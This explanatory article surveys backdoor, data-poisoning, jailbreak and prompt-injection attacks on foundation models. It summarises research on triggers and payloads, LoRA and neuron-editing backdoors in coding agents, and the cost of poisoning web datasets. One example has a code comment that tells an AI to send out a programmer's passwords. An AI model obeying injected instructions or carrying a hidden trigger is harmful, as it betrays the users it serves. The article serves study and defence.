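# Backdoor and adversarial attacks on foundation models, and how robustness against them is tested

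## What are backdoors and adversarial attacks, and what would it mean to resist them?

Foundation models are large AI models that developers train on broad data, much of it scraped from the internet, and then adapt to many uses. They include the language models behind chatbots, search tools and programming assistants. People attack them in two main ways. "Adversarial attack" usually means that the attacker builds an input that makes the model fail while it is in use. A backdoor attack starts earlier, when the attacker plants a hidden behaviour in the model that stays inactive until a chosen signal appears in the input. Because attackers search for failures or plant them, a low error rate in ordinary use is a poor guide to how the model will perform under attack.

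Researchers call the field adversarial machine learning. The closest thing it has to a common vocabulary is AI 100-2, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts attacks by the stage at which they occur, the attacker's goal, what the attacker can control and what the attacker knows. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues counted more than 11,000 papers on the subject between 2021 and July 2024.

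### Where an attacker can reach a model

Many people can influence a foundation model's training before anyone uses it. In pretraining, the model learns to predict missing or upcoming pieces of text in a corpus that can run to trillions of words. Nobody can read a corpus that large, and no single organisation controls all the web pages in it, so an attacker can get text into the training data by editing or buying some of those pages. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant or agent. The developer trains it on sample answers written by people and on people's ratings of its own answers, and teaches it to refuse certain requests. This stage uses far less data, but the data may come from many contributors, any of whom could be hostile.

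Some developers then distribute the model by publishing its weights, the learned numbers that make it up, for anyone to download and modify. Others keep the weights and offer access over the internet. A downloaded model may come from a supplier who has tampered with it.

Once the model is in use, an attacker needs only to send it an input or leave text where the model will read it. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the attacks at this stage to the fact that a language model receives its instructions and data together as one run of text. Text that should count as data can therefore act as an instruction. They compare this flaw to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a database executes commands typed into an ordinary form field.

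### Five attacks on one coding assistant

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. For example, an AI coding assistant might spot a security hole while reviewing an attacker's code. The attacker might then rename some variables and rearrange some lines, leaving the program's behaviour and the hole intact, until the assistant calls the code safe.

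In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. For example, a developer trains an assistant to refuse to write ransomware, but a user finds a wording or a series of messages that gets the assistant to write it anyway. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests, so the attacker does not need a new one for each request.

Prompt injection turns an AI assistant against an innocent user. For example, a programmer might ask for help with a bug in an open-source project where a comment in one of the files instructs any AI system reading it to send the programmer's passwords to an outside address. The assistant obeys the comment as if the programmer had written it. NIST's glossary uses the term more broadly. It calls prompt injection "direct" when a user overrides the developer's instructions and "indirect" when a third party plants instructions in outside material. The plain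 term fits the indirect kind best, because that is the only kind in which the attacker and the user are different people.

Data poisoning attacks an assistant through its training data. For example, an attacker publishes code repositories that handle passwords carelessly, the assistant's developer scrapes them into the training data, and the finished assistant writes similarly careless code for everyone. A backdoor is more selective. The attacker's repositories contain the careless code only in files with a certain header line, and sound code everywhere else. The finished assistant then writes sound code until it meets a file with that header, called the trigger, where it inserts insecure code, called the payload.

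Xu and Parhi (2025), in *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models*, class the backdoor as a special type of data poisoning. That fits the example above but not every case, because someone who controls the training run or the weights can install a backdoor without touching the dataset. A backdoor is also only one possible result of poisoning, which often leaves no trigger behind. For example, Vassilev and colleagues recount that around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to mistrain Gmail's spam filter so that their later messages would get through. By Xu and Parhi's criteria, a useful backdoor has to fire reliably, leave normal performance intact, escape notice in the data, and work across different datasets and model designs.

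The attacks also differ in what the attacker has to get hold of.

| Attack | Access to training | Access to the input |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | None | The attacker alters the item that the model judges |
| Jailbreak | None | The attacker writes the input, as the user |
| Prompt injection | None | The attacker controls a file, web page or email that the model reads |
| Data poisoning | Some of the training data | None |
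| Backdoor | Training data, training code or weights | The attacker places the trigger, unless victims supply it |

In NIST's account of attacks on classifiers, only backdoors require the attacker to control both the training data and the later input. But the exception in the last row matters for language models. If the trigger is the name of a popular software library, programmers will type it themselves, so the attacker doesn't need to control the input.

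### Origins in 2013 and 2017

Spammers and the builders of spam filters were working against each other well before deep learning, and researchers had described adversarial examples for simple filters by 2004. Modern work began in 2013, when two groups independently found that an attacker could compute adversarial examples by optimisation. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, by Biggio, Corona and colleagues (a 2013 conference paper, posted online in 2017), showed that detectors of malicious PDF files were easy to evade. The attack changes a malicious file step by step in the direction that most lowers the detector's score, while staying within a set distance of the original.

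Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial examples" while studying deep networks that recognise images. For every image they tried, they found an altered copy that the network misclassified, though it was hard to tell from the original by eye. In one set of pictures, the network labelled every altered copy an ostrich. A sizeable share of the altered images also fooled other networks, including some trained on separate data. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, concluded that classifiers with excellent test scores had not learned the concepts that determine the right label. They added that simple linear models have the same weakness, so depth does not explain it.

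Backdoors in neural networks followed in 2017. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a customer who pays an outside party to train a model, or who downloads one. They built a street-sign classifier that mistook a stop sign for a speed-limit sign when it had a particular sticker on it, while accuracy on ordinary signs fell by less than 1%. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) needed much less control over training. They added about 50 altered pictures to a face-recognition training set of around 600,000. The trained system mistook faces bearing a chosen pattern for a person of the attacker's choice more than 90% of the time. A pair of ordinary reading glasses could serve as the trigger.

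Gu and colleagues thought of adversarial examples as bugs in models built without malicious intent, and of backdoors as the work of a malicious supplier. They expected backdoors to remain possible even if adversarial examples could be prevented, because neural networks normally work by detecting particular properties of an input and responding differently to them.

### Threat models

How dangerous an attack is depends on who mounts it. A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows and can access, and what resources the attacker has. Biggio and colleagues described attackers by their goal, knowledge and capability, and the NIST taxonomy follows roughly the same scheme.

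The taxonomy lists four goals for attacks on generative models. An attacker may want to stop the coding assistant from working at all (an availability breakdown), make it produce what the attacker wants instead of what its users want (an integrity violation), extract private data or confidential information about the model (a privacy compromise), or get past the developer's restrictions (misuse enablement, which includes jailbreaks). The same technique can serve several of these goals.

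Attackers with more access to a model usually know more about it. An attacker with white-box access can see the model's weights and its gradients, which show how each small change to the input would affect the output. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. Vassilev and colleagues put a range of grey-box attackers in between, such as one who knows the model's design but not its weights. They call black-box attacks the most practical, and say the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test a system against the worst adversary it could face. Keeping a model secret protects it less than one might expect. Biggio and colleagues also modelled an attacker who had never seen the trained detector, but who collects similar data, trains a substitute, and works out the attack on the substitute.

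The attacker's budget often determines whether an attack succeeds, although the taxonomy doesn't list it as a separate category. Budget can mean money, time, the number of queries the attacker may send, or the number of training examples the attacker may plant. For image classifiers, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

The two 2017 papers make different assumptions about the attacker. In *BadNets*, the attacker runs the whole training process and can even set the weights by hand, but the customer fixes the network's architecture and the attacker never sees the customer's test data. The attacker that Chen and colleagues describe knows neither the model nor the training set and can add only a few dozen pictures, as a single dishonest employee on a data-collection team might. Screening the training data could in principle stop that employee, but it doesn't help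 a customer whose supplier holds the data, so a defence is hard to assess without a threat model.

### Robustness as worst-case performance

Developers usually grade a model by average accuracy, the share of ordinary test inputs on which it gives the right answer. Robustness is instead the model's performance under the most damaging attack in a stated set of permitted attacks, so a single successful attack from that set is enough to defeat the model.

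For images the set has a neat definition. Treat an image x as a list of pixel values, let f(x) be the classifier's answer, and let δ be a change to the pixels. The classifier is robust at x, within a bound ε, if

f(x + δ) = f(x) for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

In words, no change of size ε or less alters the answer. The bars denote a measure of size, commonly the largest change to any single pixel, with ε set at 8/255, or eight steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier gets right under every permitted δ. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still frames the problem as a very small distance between the original input and the one that fools the network.

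A model's average accuracy can be very different from its worst-case accuracy. Szegedy and colleagues trained small networks to read handwritten digits, and the better ones got fewer than 2% of test digits wrong. Accuracy was still 51% under random noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable to people, but changes crafted to cause errors, about one-sixteenth as strong, reduced it to zero. The researchers proposed that adversarial examples sit in small pockets around ordinary images, which random sampling almost never hits but optimisation finds easily. Testing with more random noise would therefore have revealed very little.

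An attacker designs a backdoored model to perform well on ordinary inputs but misbehave on inputs that contain a trigger. In *BadNets*, the customer accepts the model only if its accuracy on held-out data reaches a target, and the attacker trains the model to meet that target. The model passes despite the backdoor because the held-out data contain no triggers.

For data poisoning, the permitted set contains training sets instead of inputs. Let f_D be the model trained on a dataset D. Training resists poisoning of up to k examples at an input x if f_D′(x) = f_D(x) for every dataset D′ that an attacker can make from D by adding or altering at most k examples.

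Nobody has found a comparable set for language. Text comes in discrete units, and the number of changed characters is a bad measure of how much the meaning has changed. Adding "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. A prompt can also look completely different and still mean the same thing. For example, Vassilev and colleagues describe chatbots that refused a request when a forbidden word appeared in plain English but complied when the word was drawn with keyboard characters.

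Rando, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that jailbreaks are harder to define formally than attacks on image classifiers. For images, it makes sense to measure an attack's distance from the original, because changing a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog doesn't fool a classifier that then labels it a dog. A jailbreak has no original to compare against, and the developer wants the model never to produce harmful output, whatever the input, so an attacker may use any text. "Harmful" also has no formal definition. Non-experts have trouble judging whether instructions for a weapon would work, and a user who asks a model to repeat a harmful passage technically obtains harmful text without revealing a meaningful weakness in the model.

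Rando and colleagues also report a more hopeful view, that jailbreaks are the simpler problem because a defence only has to prevent one kind of behaviour, while an image classifier must classify everything correctly. This advantage is limited because people disagree about which outputs count as that kind of behaviour.

Researchers limited attacks on images to small pixel changes partly for convenience. A secure system must resist these changes and much more, because real attackers do not keep to that limit. Researchers reviewed 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation.

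Evaluators mostly test language models by trying attacks and counting how many succeed. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts, or of targets, on which the attack works. It covers only the attacks the evaluators tried, and it depends on how they defined success. Even when the ASR is low, an adaptive attack, designed against the particular defence, may succeed more often.

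## How does a backdoor get into a foundation model?

A single training objective can teach a model both to behave normally on ordinary inputs and to misbehave when the trigger appears. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, give a typical version, in which the attacker looks for the weights θ that minimise

L_clean(θ) + λ · L_backdoor(θ).

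A loss measures how far a model's outputs are from the desired ones. L_clean is the average loss on ordinary prompts with good answers. L_backdoor is the average loss on prompts that contain the trigger, with the answers the attacker wants. The weight λ sets how much L_backdoor counts relative to L_clean. Raising λ makes the backdoor more reliable but may harm the model's performance on ordinary prompts.

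An attacker who runs the training can choose λ, but for one who can only slip examples into someone else's dataset, the share of poisoned examples has the same effect. If poisoned examples make up a fraction ρ of the data, and training gives every example equal weight, the average loss is (1 − ρ) · L_clean + ρ · L_backdoor. This is equivalent to setting λ to ρ/(1 − ρ), or about 0.05 when 5% of the examples are poisoned. Such a small weight can be enough because the clean examples do not contain the trigger, so they do not teach the model to ignore it.

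### Why benchmark scores barely move

An ordinary benchmark estimates performance on clean inputs, which L_clean protects. If a fraction q of the questions contain the trigger, the backdoor can change the score by at most q when it fires. For example, if a trigger word appears in one in 1,000 questions, a 500-question benchmark has about a 60% chance of not containing it, and a single occurrence would lower the score by at most 0.2 percentage points.

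Attackers can also train the model to activate the backdoor only when the trigger is present. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Plants the Trigger*, fine-tuned four open models to stop refusing harmful requests once a certain word had appeared in the conversation. They paired each poisoned conversation with a near-copy that lacked the word and ended in a refusal. When a harmful request followed an ordinary opening exchange, the fine-tuned models still refused at least 96% of the time.

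Poisoning sometimes lowers a model's ordinary performance. On MT-Bench, which scores conversational ability out of ten, Llama 2 went from 5.20 to 5.28 when 5% of its training data was poisoned, but Google's Gemma fell from 4.51 to 4.12 with 10% poisoned. Someone who had only the poisoned Gemma would have had little reason to find 4.12 suspicious.

### Points of entry

Poisoning the web text used in pretraining requires the least access, but the attacker cannot control how the developer filters the text or trains the model afterwards. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used this method against agents, which are models that act through software tools. They tried two forms of poison, which they call declaration-based and demonstration-based, and one of their attacks aims to run the attacker's code on the victim's machine.

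Instruction data, the sample answers used in post-training, is a smaller target. An attacker has to contribute to a dataset that a developer uses, or publish one that developers will adopt. *Rethinking Reasoning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) surveys several such attacks. One, virtual prompt injection, trains the model to act in chosen situations as if the user had added an extra instruction. *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes attacks that give poisoned examples false labels from "clean-label" attacks, in which the labels stay correct and a reviewer who checks them finds nothing wrong.

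Developers also train models on human preference data, in which people compare two answers and mark the better one. Typically a separate reward model learns to predict these choices, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), Rando and Tramèr considered a hostile annotator who adds a secret word to harmful requests and marks the harmful answer as the better one. Adding the word to a request then works as a universal jailbreak. They found this backdoor considerably harder to plant than earlier ones. The poisoned data has to change the reward model's scores enough that the language model learns from them to give harmful answers when the word is present.

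Developers often train agents on recordings of a stronger model carrying out tasks on websites or in software, which gives attackers another way to insert a backdoor. An attacker without access to the dataset can leave a prompt injection on a page that the stronger model will visit. If the model follows the injected instructions, the recording will contain a malicious action, which then becomes a training example for the agent.

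Someone who wants to distribute a tampered model can train it directly, and adapters make this cheap. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour while the original weights stay fixed. In the common LoRA method, the adapted version of a weight matrix W is

W′ = W + AB,

where A and B are much thinner matrices whose product has the same shape as W. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, but A and B can together hold as few as 65,536 when the inner dimension is eight. The coding-agent attack in *Kerkoporta* (2026) uses LoRA to plant a backdoor in two small Qwen3.5 models. Its training data come from a collection of about 15,000 coding tasks, and a round of reinforcement learning follows. The targets include Claude Code and Codex, two widely used programs that connect a model to a programmer's files and tools.

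A learned prompt is a short sequence of numbers that a model reads along with its normal input. Developers train the sequence and leave the model unchanged. Anyone who supplies the sequence can train a backdoor into it, and this attack has worked well against medical image models.

Both surveys also count attacks that involve no training as backdoors. In BadChain, for instance, the attacker puts worked examples with a corrupted reasoning step into the prompt, and the model imitates them. The weights do not change, so the effect lasts only as long as the attacker's text stays in the prompt. In that respect, these attacks are more like prompt injection than a backdoor in a model.

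### Editing a handful of neurons

An attacker who can edit a model's weights may not need to train it. In *Lazare, veni foras*, which Microsoft released in November 2026, Zeng, Severi and colleagues turned capable agents into saboteurs by editing fewer than ten neurons, a method they call Lazarus.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its last feed-forward layer, one of the final steps before it picks a token, contains thousands of neurons. Each neuron has gate weights, which determine when it activates, and output weights, which determine which tokens it makes more likely. Some neurons are dormant, meaning they hardly ever activate and deleting them barely changes the model's predictions. The attacker edits the weights of a dormant neuron so that it activates when the trigger is in the text and strongly promotes the first token of a command. Once the model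 writes that token, the token becomes part of the text and activates another edited neuron, which promotes the next token. A command of P tokens therefore needs about P neurons.

The attacker can calculate the new weights with a formula and then refine them with a few hundred training steps that don't change the rest of the model. The backdoor only needs to make the agent run a short command, which can download a longer program from the attacker's server and run it with the agent's permissions. Zeng and colleagues report that in February 2026 Claude Code, running the Opus 4.5 model, made the central discovery on its own, which was that dormant neurons could be edited one by one and chained together.

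The team used 23 example sessions to edit seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in the last layer of Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model built for command-line work. The model then produced the command in at least 98.8% of test sessions with the trigger and in none of those without it. The much larger Qwen3.6-27B was harder to control. Editing six neurons made it produce the command 51% of the time with 23 examples and 83.7% with 2,393. One edit reached 40% accuracy in an agent format it had not been fitted to, so an attacker benefits from knowing how the victim will run the model.

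These percentages count commands written, and the test command only printed a harmless marker. A completed attack would also have to get past any sandbox, network restriction or human approval. The edited Qwen models still performed fairly well on ordinary tasks. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026), their pass rate went from 46.59% to 42.05% on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of agent tasks. That would match a drop from 41 to 37 tasks solved out of 88, which is small enough to be chance.

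### Triggers

The oldest triggers in text are rare strings. Zhao and colleagues describe a classifier that labels reviews as positive or negative, but always outputs "negative" when the text contains a meaningless pair of letters. Such a string almost never occurs by accident, so testing is unlikely to reveal the backdoor. But a reader or a filter can detect the odd string, and someone has to add it to the input.

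A trigger made of ordinary text can appear in a model's input without the attacker's help. In one of Zeng and colleagues' examples, the trigger is a calendar date that appears in the agent's terminal, so the backdoor stays inactive until that date. In another, it is the name of a software project, which restricts the attack to people working on that project. One of the backdoors that Mahmoud and colleagues study gives dangerous first-aid advice when the prompt names a particular country. But the more often the trigger text occurs, the more likely a tester is to set off the backdoor by chance.

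A backdoor's trigger can be a literary style or a sentence structure. The attacker rewrites training examples in that style or structure and attaches the payload to them. Searching the data for odd strings does not help, because the trigger is spread over the whole passage. Zhao and colleagues report that attackers can use a language model to do the rewriting.

Token position can trigger a backdoor even when the text itself contains no signal. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) exploit a language model's need to track each token's position to process text in sequence. They train the model to misbehave once its input reaches a certain length. A normal conversation can grow to that length, and the model then makes a malicious tool call although nobody has typed anything unusual. The attacker can also combine the length condition with a trigger word, so that a tester who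 happens to use the word in a short prompt won't activate the backdoor.

Some triggers depend on several turns of a conversation. Attackers have split a trigger across several of the user's messages, or tied the payload to the turn number. In Zhang and colleagues' attack, the model writes the trigger itself. The user first asks an innocent question that tends to make the model use a certain uncommon word. Once that word is in the conversation history, the user makes a harmful request and the model complies. Filters that inspect only the user's messages miss the trigger because it is in the model's answer.

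The word that Zhang and colleagues chose appears in between 0.02% and 0.2% of the exchanges in three large collections of chatbot conversations. Rarer words would be less likely to activate the backdoor by accident, but they are difficult to elicit without suspicious phrasing. The reported success rates, from 84% to 100%, count only conversations in which the word appeared. At a 5% poisoning rate, Gemma produced the word after 22% of the opening questions, so the whole attack worked on the first try about 22% of the time, compared with about 56% for Llama 2. An attacker can see whether the word has appeared and ask again if it hasn't, so these low rates slow the attack more than they prevent it. A larger flaw is that Gemma still complied with about 17% of the harmful requests that came after it had failed to produce the word in response to an opening question designed to elicit it.

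### Payloads

Wrong answers are the simplest payload, and a fixed wrong label is simpler than false text. Zhao and colleagues suggest that backdoors are easier to plant in classification than in translation or question answering, because a classifier has only a few possible outputs to link with the trigger.

Other payloads change which requests the model refuses. They can remove refusals to help a user who knows the trigger, or add refusals that harm everyone else, such as turning down a harmless translation request. Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a password lock, which makes the model refuse requests unless a secret phrase is present.

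A backdoor's payload can be insecure code in a coding assistant or an action in an agent. Wen and colleagues made a model reveal its system prompt, the developer's confidential instructions. A malicious tool call can do more damage, such as deleting files or sending passwords elsewhere before anyone reads the output. The same backdoor is much more dangerous in an agent with access to a company's servers than in a chatbot.

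Some attacks corrupt the reasoning that many current models write out before they answer. Hu and colleagues' survey of reasoning backdoors describes models that skip the reasoning when a trigger appears, and others that reason at enormous length, wasting the victim's money and time. Subtler attacks insert a false step into an otherwise coherent-looking argument. In SABER, an attack on code generation, the corrupted steps lead to programs that run but do the wrong thing. A user who checks the reasoning for gaps may find none, and a monitor that flags only missing or garbled reasoning will not help much.

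### Image-text models

Models that connect images with language have the same weakness. Many are based on CLIP, which has one network for images and one for text, each of which turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Contrastive training moves the embeddings of an image and its caption closer together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart. To classify a new image, the user writes a caption for each possible class and picks the one whose embedding is closest to the image's.

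An attacker can poison this training by publishing pictures that contain a small patch, with captions that name a class of the attacker's choice. The image network then learns to place any picture with the patch near that class. Carlini and Terzis showed in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) that 300 poisoned pictures in a dataset of three million were enough. The result mattered because developers collect such pairs from the web with little or no checking.

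In recent work on medical models, the backdoor enters at a later stage. Hospitals have few labelled images, so they may adapt a model with a learned prompt instead of retraining the whole model. *BAPLe++* (Khan, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a dishonest service provider who returns a backdoored prompt to a customer, and an attacker who posts one in a public repository. In both cases the attacker trains the prompt and the trigger together, with an objective like the one above, and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The trigger combines a small patch in the corner of the image with faint noise that changes no pixel by more than 8/255. The experiments used 32 images per class and poisoned 5% of the training data.

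| Model and task | Accuracy with a clean prompt | Accuracy with a backdoored prompt | Triggered images given the attacker's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP, COVID-19 chest X-rays | 82.2% | 81.3% | 99.6% |
| MedCLIP, MIMIC chest X-rays | 58.5% | 47.2% | 99.1% |
| BioMedCLIP, pneumonia X-rays | 58.2% | 63.6% | 99.9% |
| PLIP, colorectal tissue | 90.8% | 87.8% | 98.2% |
| QuiltNet, digestive-system tissue | 90.6% | 90.3% | 82.0% |

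Khan and colleagues ran the backdoored prompts themselves but took the clean-prompt figures from an earlier paper on the same attack, so small differences in accuracy mean little. The drop of 11 percentage points on the MIMIC X-rays is too large to ignore, and they attribute part of it to the attack. A hospital that knew what accuracy to expect on that task might have noticed the drop.

Backdoored prompts can also work on models other than the one they were trained for. A prompt and trigger made for MedCLIP worked almost as well on BioMedCLIP as ones made for BioMedCLIP itself, with a loss of less than ten percentage points. Those made for BioMedCLIP transferred much less well to MedCLIP. Either way, the attacker must still get the trigger into the X-ray or tissue image before the model processes it, which requires some access to the hospital's systems or to the images on their way there.

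### The supply chain in 2026

Most organisations download a foundation model, or a modified version of one, instead of training their own from scratch, and they often add datasets and adapters from other people. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a report from Microsoft's security researchers, describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code.

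*AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet TechNews, reports that Katie Paxton-Fear showed in July 2026 that she could poison an open-weight model in an hour for less than $100. Paxton-Fear is a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University and also works with the software-security company Semgrep. Together with Lazarus, her demonstration suggests that a lack of money or computing power will stop few attackers, though they still have to get somebody to run the altered model.

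Getting a backdoor into a foundation model may not be very hard. *Ghost Hunt*, a November 2026 post by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, counted more than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names. These are copies of open models that somebody has modified to remove the tendency to refuse requests. Individuals uploaded most of them, and some have been downloaded millions of times. Every copy has different weights from the original, so a difference alone would not reveal a backdoor. Companies that train their own models are also at risk because, as The Hacker News points out, an insider, or an intruder with a stolen account or access to the build systems, could edit the weights before release.

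Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a real attack that used a backdoor in a foundation model's weights. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that Microsoft has not seen attackers use the Lazarus technique. The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that such attacks are not happening. Microsoft's observation covers a single technique, and a backdoor that has not been triggered has no victim to report it. One that has been triggered might look like an ordinary mistake by the model, particularly if the payload is a flawed line of code or bad advice.

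Criminals also have simpler methods, such as putting malware in the program code around a model. *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* (Kovacs, November 2026) reports that two releases of a Microsoft software package for building AI agents contained malware. It stole credentials for cloud and code-hosting accounts as soon as Python started on the victim's computer. The theft did not require any model to misbehave.

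Model files can also carry ordinary malware, which news reports sometimes call a backdoor too. Python's pickle format, long a common way to store weights, can run hidden code when somebody loads the file. Security software can search for that code, and newer formats such as safetensors store only the numbers and a description of them, so there is no code to run. Neither precaution works against a backdoor in the weights, because the harm comes from what the model does with the numbers. Pogorelec reports that reliably detecting edits like Lazarus requires the original weights for comparison.

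## How much poisoned data is needed, and does later training remove the backdoor?

An attacker who poisons web text must get enough of it into the training data, and its effect must survive any training the developer does afterwards. Someone with access to the weights can avoid both obstacles.

Researchers used to express the amount of poisoned data an attacker needs as a percentage of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues assumed an attacker who controls 0.1% of the pretraining data, or a billion tokens for every trillion in the corpus. If an attack requires a fixed percentage, the attacker needs proportionally more poisoned data for a larger corpus, so models become harder to attack as developers train them on more text.

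### The cost of altering a web dataset

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, found two cheap ways to get chosen content into widely used datasets. One works because many image datasets are only lists of captions and web addresses, and each user downloads the pictures separately. Some of the addresses are on domains whose registration has lapsed, so anyone can buy those domains and put up different pictures. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. The attacker cannot change the captions, but can choose domains whose captions suit the attack. When Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 of the roughly 400 million images in a private copy of the dataset, the model trained on it misclassified a chosen picture 60% of the time.

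The other method targets Wikipedia. Volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but developers train on snapshots of the site, and Wikipedia copies pages into each snapshot in a predictable order. An attacker who can estimate when a page will be copied can edit it shortly beforehand, and the snapshot keeps the edit even if a volunteer removes it minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that this could work for 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles, though they made no edits themselves and expected bans and rate limits to keep a real attacker below that figure.

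Zhang and colleagues used this estimate to argue that poisoning 0.1% of the training data was realistic. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the training data for OLMo, an open model, so poisoning 6.5% of Wikipedia would poison nearly 0.3% of the total. But the share an attacker could poison depends heavily on the corpus. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found that Wikipedia made up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a newer corpus. The same attack would poison about 0.004% of the documents in that corpus.

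The maintainers of six datasets that Carlini and colleagues examined have since made the expired-domain attack harder by adding cryptographic hashes, which let users check that a downloaded image is identical to the original. The check also rejects images that have been changed harmlessly, for example by resizing. Of 2.9 million images from one 2018 dataset that were still online in 2023, only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so a developer who enforces the check loses a lot of good data.

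### 250 documents

Zhang and colleagues trained models of every size on the same 100 billion tokens, so their experiments could not separate the effect of the percentage of poison from the effect of the amount. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) did separate them. The collaboration, which included the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (weights). The standard training set had 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using a computing budget well, so the smallest models were trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. Some of the 600-million and 2-billion models were trained on half or twice the standard amount.

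The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set, and ran every combination three times with different random seeds. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The team detected gibberish by measuring perplexity, which is high when each token is improbable given the text before it. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

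With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every size. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so for the largest model the poison came to

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens, and 420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016% of the data.

The same 420,000 tokens made up 0.0035% of the data for a 600-million-parameter model. The percentage fell by a factor of more than 20 between the smallest and largest models, but the attack still worked.

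The team tested no number of poisoned documents between 100 and 250, so the threshold can only be placed somewhere in that range. It may be slightly lower for larger models. In charts Anthropic published with the study, the models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters began to produce gibberish after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, and the 600-million-parameter model after about 150 to 250.

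The number of poisoned documents probably matters so much because clean documents rarely contain the trigger, so adding more of them does little to weaken the backdoor. Larger models also tend to learn more from each example, which may offset any dilution by clean data.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a different payload. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. Each example was less effective when many were packed into one batch, the group of examples used for a single update of the weights. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn a backdoor. If an attacker's documents were scattered across the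 web, they would be spread over separate updates without any extra effort by the attacker.

Fine-tuning gave similar results. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. They also used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo the German-switching backdoor. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. In curves fitted to the fine-tuning results, the number of poisoned examples needed grows roughly as ln(ln n), where n is the size of the dataset. The value of ln(ln n) rises only from 1.93 to 2.44 as n goes from 1,000 to 100,000. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, mattered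 much more. With a dataset of 1,000 examples, a sixteenfold increase in the learning rate cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20.

### From a web page to the training data

Anyone can write 250 documents, but a developer's crawler has to find them and its filters have to let them through. Graf and colleagues estimated the odds for text posted in the comment sections of ordinary websites. They multiplied three probabilities: that a crawled page has a comment section, that the comment survives when software extracts the page's main text, and that the page then passes the developer's quality filters. For one recent web crawl and the Dolma 3 filters, the result was

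0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

At that rate, an attacker would need to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the corpus. Most attempts would fail because the page has no comment section. An attacker who posts only where comments are possible would need about 6,300 successful posts, and automated spam could easily produce that many.

That figure probably overstates how easy the attack would be. Graf and colleagues replaced existing comments in stored copies of pages instead of posting on live websites, so no spam filter or moderator could block them. Their comments also averaged only 37.5 words. The threshold of 250 comes from Souly and colleagues, who used much longer documents, whereas 250 comments would contain only about 9,400 words in total. If the amount of poisoned text matters as well as the number of documents, an attacker would need many more comments.

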